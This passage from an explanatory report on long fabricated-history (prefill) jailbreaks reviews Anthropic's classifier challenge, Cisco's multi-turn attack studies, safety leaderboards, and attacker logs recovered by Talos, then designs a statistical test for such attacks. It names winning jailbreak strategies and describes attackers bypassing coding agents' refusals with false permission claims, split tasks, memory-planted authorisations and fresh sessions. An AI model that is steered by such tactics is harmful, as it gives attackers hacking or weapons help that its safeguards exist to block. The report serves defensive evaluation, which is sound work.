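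The last column is possible if the provider stores the results of processing earlier tokens. Anthropic's exchange classifier uses such a cache while the model writes, and a probe reuses activations that the protected model already computes. The model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work isn't strictly proportional to length, but the provider avoids processing the same text hundreds of times. A probe can use only the information in those activations, which the fabricated history may have distorted. It is also tied to one model, whereas a separate classifier can protect several.

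## What short tests show about long attacks

Pola's objection that a test with one fabricated turn couldn't justify allowing prefill was about a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025. Companies have since published much larger tests, and some logs from real attackers have become public. Few of these sources include histories anywhere near hundreds of turns long.

### Anthropic's public challenge

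From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the first Constitutional Classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each requiring a detailed answer to a different question about chemical weapons. HackerOne ran the challenge with Anthropic, and its account, *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, lists the prizes as $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 for the first to pass them all with a single universal jailbreak.

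According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants had by the end. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline because its author had to give the model parts of the previous answer.

The most successful strategies were ciphers, role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. So people could beat the classifiers within a week, apparently without a long prefill.

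The announcement doesn't mention prefill, so it doesn't show whether Pola's impression that the challenge allowed only one fabricated turn is right. If it is, the result isn't evidence about long prefills.

A participant could still have pasted hundreds of invented exchanges into one message as an embedded dialogue, if the interface accepted a message that long. Somebody probably tried, with $20,000 on offer. But in Pola's own experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined every question that followed an embedded dialogue. The model may therefore have refused such attempts before the classifiers had anything to catch. Fabricated turns under real role tags would have tested the classifiers properly.

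Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks in the paid trial before the challenge, since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Partial successes may have been common in the public challenge. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, the same as the total number of participants, although that total may include only people who passed at least one level. Requiring a universal jailbreak is less of a problem for long prefills than for most attacks, because an attacker can keep the same history and change only the final request.

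The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. If the interface had accepted long prefills and nobody had succeeded with one, that would have been good evidence for Hubinger's view.

Anthropic also tested an updated version of the classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, and the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The announcement mentions very long prompts as a known kind of jailbreak but gives no separate rate for them, so the average could hide a serious weakness to long prompts. For example, if 5% of the prompts had been long and 80% of those had succeeded, the overall rate would still have been 4.4% if about 0.4% of the other prompts had succeeded.

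### Fifteen closed models in short conversations

The networking company Cisco has tested newer models in conversations of several turns. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 closed models from five companies. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also attacked it in conversations where the attacker could react to its replies. Across the models, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. The table shows seven of the models.

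| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The models ranked very differently in conversations than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite was one of the four weakest on single prompts but the strongest in conversations, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from the middle of the range to second worst. If a few turns can change the order this much, a buyer has no reason to assume it would stay the same at 300 turns.

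The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turns, though. All three Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts, which is odd because an attacker in a conversation can open with any prompt that works on its own. Being able to continue shouldn't make the attacker less successful. The two tests probably used prompts of different difficulty or counted successes differently.

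How attacks were counted may explain part of it. Conley and Chang report 6,986 "attacks" in 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 per conversation, but don't make clear whether an attack is one message or a longer attempt. If it is one message and its reply, the conversations averaged about five turns, and one where the attacker got what he wanted only at the fifth message would count as one success in five, or 20%. If an attack is a longer attempt, the conversations were longer, but Conley and Chang don't say how long. They list turn depth among the things they evaluated but don't break down success by depth, and they warn that the collection may under-represent failures that take a long time to develop.

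The figures are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Each model faced about 466 attacks in about 97 conversations. The margin of error on the 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 2.9 percentage points either way if all 466 attacks were independent, and about 6.3 points if only the conversations were. Chance could explain the order of the five Claude models, which range from 11.16% to 16.20%, but not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

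An earlier Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), found a more uniform pattern in eight open-weight models. Cisco says attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and 92.78% of the time on Mistral Large-2.

In the 2026 comparison, the attackers used role-play, misdirection, reworded versions of refused requests, requests split into parts, and gradual escalation. In all of these attacks, the model wrote its own replies. A model can resist this kind of pressure by staying consistent with its earlier refusals, which remain in the history. In a long prefill, the attacker has replaced those refusals with compliance, so a tendency towards consistency would help the attacker. The same tendency could therefore raise a model's score in Cisco's test and make it more vulnerable to fabricated turns.

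Turning on reasoning halved the attack success rate on Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) also found that a thinking mode helped against adaptive multi-turn attacks, while larger models were not reliably more robust. Reasoning might help against long prefills as well, if it helps the model detect that 300 compliant replies are out of character. But it might also lead the model to treat those replies as a precedent. Testing the same fabricated histories with and without reasoning would show which effect is stronger.

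Cisco's figures do little to support either Hubinger's claim or Pola's objection to it, because Conley and Chang tested models without the content filters that companies add to their products.

### Newer safety rankings

Two public rankings appeared in December 2026. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces a safety index. The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction or endangering children. Models also gain points for answering similar but harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the top score.

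The index combines four public tests with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold up under "common adversarial techniques". Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated techniques. Even if some of the attacks use several turns, a combined score can't show how the success rate changes as turns are added. Comparisons between closed and open models are also hard to interpret, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where safeguards outside the model may intervene, but runs open models without safety classifiers.

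The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on the same day, with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened "under sustained pressure", but doesn't say how many turns or attempts that involved. The tracker's figures for prompt injection count how often a model gives way within 15 attempts. An attacker can start each attempt in an empty conversation, so 15 attempts are not the same as a history of 15 turns.

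### What recovered logs show about real attackers

Outsiders have little evidence for checking Pola's claim that real attackers "typically" prefill hundreds of turns. One source is *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report by Cisco's threat research group, Talos. Talos collected attackers' prompt logs, which tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on their users' computers. The attackers had put these files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

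Most of these attackers succeeded with simple methods. They told the model that they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. Some split a task across several sessions and files so that no single request revealed its purpose. One wrote a claim of permission into the tool's memory, where it would apply to every later session. Cisco Talos encountered no sophisticated encoding and describes no fabricated histories.

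In one operation, a model performed more than 4,200 tool actions across two sessions while its user described the work as a competition. But the model took those actions itself, so the histories were genuine.

A longer conversation didn't always help the attacker either. One person got a model to build a basic tool for flooding servers with traffic, supposedly to test his own network. As his later requests revealed the real targets, the model objected more and more strongly. Axios reports that some attackers opened a new session mid-task to get past the model's restrictions. They evidently preferred a shorter history, perhaps because the old one contained refusals or revealed their purpose. A fabricated history has neither problem unless the attacker writes it badly, so this preference is weak evidence of how well long prefills would work.

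The logs also come from places where long prefills are unlikely to appear. A coding tool builds the message list itself, and its user normally types only the user turns. Someone who wanted 300 fabricated turns would more likely write a program that calls the API directly, and the tool's prompt log wouldn't record those requests. Careful attackers are also less likely to leave their files exposed.

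The type of harm matters too. Talos studied hacking, fraud and spam. Models have to help security professionals with similar work, and they often accept a claim of permission. A person asking about nerve agents has no equally convincing excuse and may need a stronger attack. The security company Bitsight found jailbreak prompts from as early as 2023 still circulating on criminal forums. Prompts from these forums have a different bias, because a prompt for a consumer chatbot has to work as ordinary user text, without any fabricated turns.

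None of this evidence supports the word "typically". Talos' findings suggest the opposite for hackers who use coding tools, since simple claims usually worked. But the logs can't show that long prefills are rare among people who call an API directly.

A provider could estimate how many fabricated messages real attacks contain by checking each request that its classifiers flag as harmful and counting the assistant messages that match no reply its models wrote. This would require keeping at least a short fingerprint of each reply. The provider could then publish the share of flagged requests with more than 10, 100 or 300 unmatched messages, without revealing any customer's text. The count would miss attacks that the classifiers didn't flag and attacks on open models that people run on their own computers.

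### A test at the relevant lengths

An adequate test would vary the number of fabricated exchanges and keep everything else as constant as possible. Suitable lengths would be 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 exchanges, which are evenly spaced on a log-log plot, with 512 held back to check predictions. At each length, the testers would send the same exchanges twice, once as fabricated turns with real role tags and once as an embedded dialogue, because Pola got very different results with the two.

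Tests also need to match each harmful history with a harmless one that has the same number of exchanges and roughly the same number of tokens, to separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of length. The final requests should also be paired, each harmful one with a harmless one. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a benchmark with more than 1,000 adversarial prompts, each matched with a harmless one to detect excessive refusals. Putting such pairs at the end of long histories would show how often a defence blocks people who have had a long but legitimate conversation.

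Testers should run every attack with and without the defence. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a low success rate is due to the defence or to a model that would have resisted anyway, as GPT-4o mostly did in the SafeEnd experiments.

The attackers should know how the defence works and have time to adapt to it. They should develop their attacks on one set of requests, and the testers should measure success on another. The testers should also report how many attempts the attackers made during development, because a defence can look strong when the attackers gave up early.

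If the judge is a language model, it should see only the final request and the reply, since 300 compliant exchanges might influence the judge too. People would have to check a sample of its decisions. In Anthropic's challenge, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for one question. Most participants ran the grader again. If a test counted ungraded replies as failed attacks, errors of this size could hide a success rate of 1%.

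### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose that a defence stops all of 300 attacks at a length of 256 exchanges. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts. The last column of the table shows what the remaining uncertainty could mean if an attacker made 100 more independent attempts.

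| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

This limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published results from testing four models, each against 1,500 attacks built from more than 60 publicly known techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is large and convincing. For the two models with none, however, the 0.2% limit in the table would apply only to further attacks from the same mixture. It would not apply to long prefills, which could make up only a small part of the mixture,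 if they were in it at all. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers write ten histories and try each with 30 requests, a flaw in one history affects 30 results at once. A standard correction gives the effective number of attempts:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number that share a history, and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With n = 300, m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of attempts is about 77, and the highest plausible success rate rises from 1% to 3.8%. Writing a new history for every attempt avoids this loss, and software can generate the histories.

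### Measuring the slope

Testers cannot predict an attack's success rate at 512 exchanges from its rate at 256 alone, however precisely they measure it. They need the slope of the negative log-likelihood (NLL) curve and the slope's margin of error, which depends heavily on the range of lengths tested.

Suppose each average NLL is accurate to within about 10% (one standard error) and a defence appears to have made the slope exactly zero. The 95% margin on the slope is about ±0.20 if the tests used 1, 2 and 4 shots, and about ±0.045 if they used 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.

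In the invented example from earlier, the harmful reply has an NLL of 8 at one shot, or a probability of 0.03%. The short test's best estimate is a slope of zero, so at 256 shots the probability would still be 0.03%. But the test can't rule out a slope of −0.20, which would lower the NLL to 2.6 and raise the probability to about 7%, a serious failure. At the edge of the longer test's margin, the probability would be only about 0.2%.

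The calculation assumes that the power law holds. Testers can check this by fitting the power law, a version with a floor, and the Bayesian curve to the results up to 256 exchanges, then comparing each prediction with the held-back measurement at 512. If none comes close, they shouldn't extrapolate any further.

Outsiders often can't get the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a chosen reply from a closed model. They could instead fit a curve to the attack success rate at each length, but when nearly every attempt fails, estimating a slope takes many more attempts. The companies can read the probabilities from their own models, so they can run this part of the test more easily.

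Testing six lengths and two forms, with harmful and harmless histories and the defence on and off, makes 48 combinations. At 300 attempts each, that comes to 14,400 attempts, and at 100 tokens per exchange, the histories would total about 205 million tokens. Adding harmless final requests would double both figures, and developing the adaptive attacks would add more. But participants in Anthropic's challenge had more than 300,000 chat interactions in a week, about twenty times as many as the 14,400 attempts.
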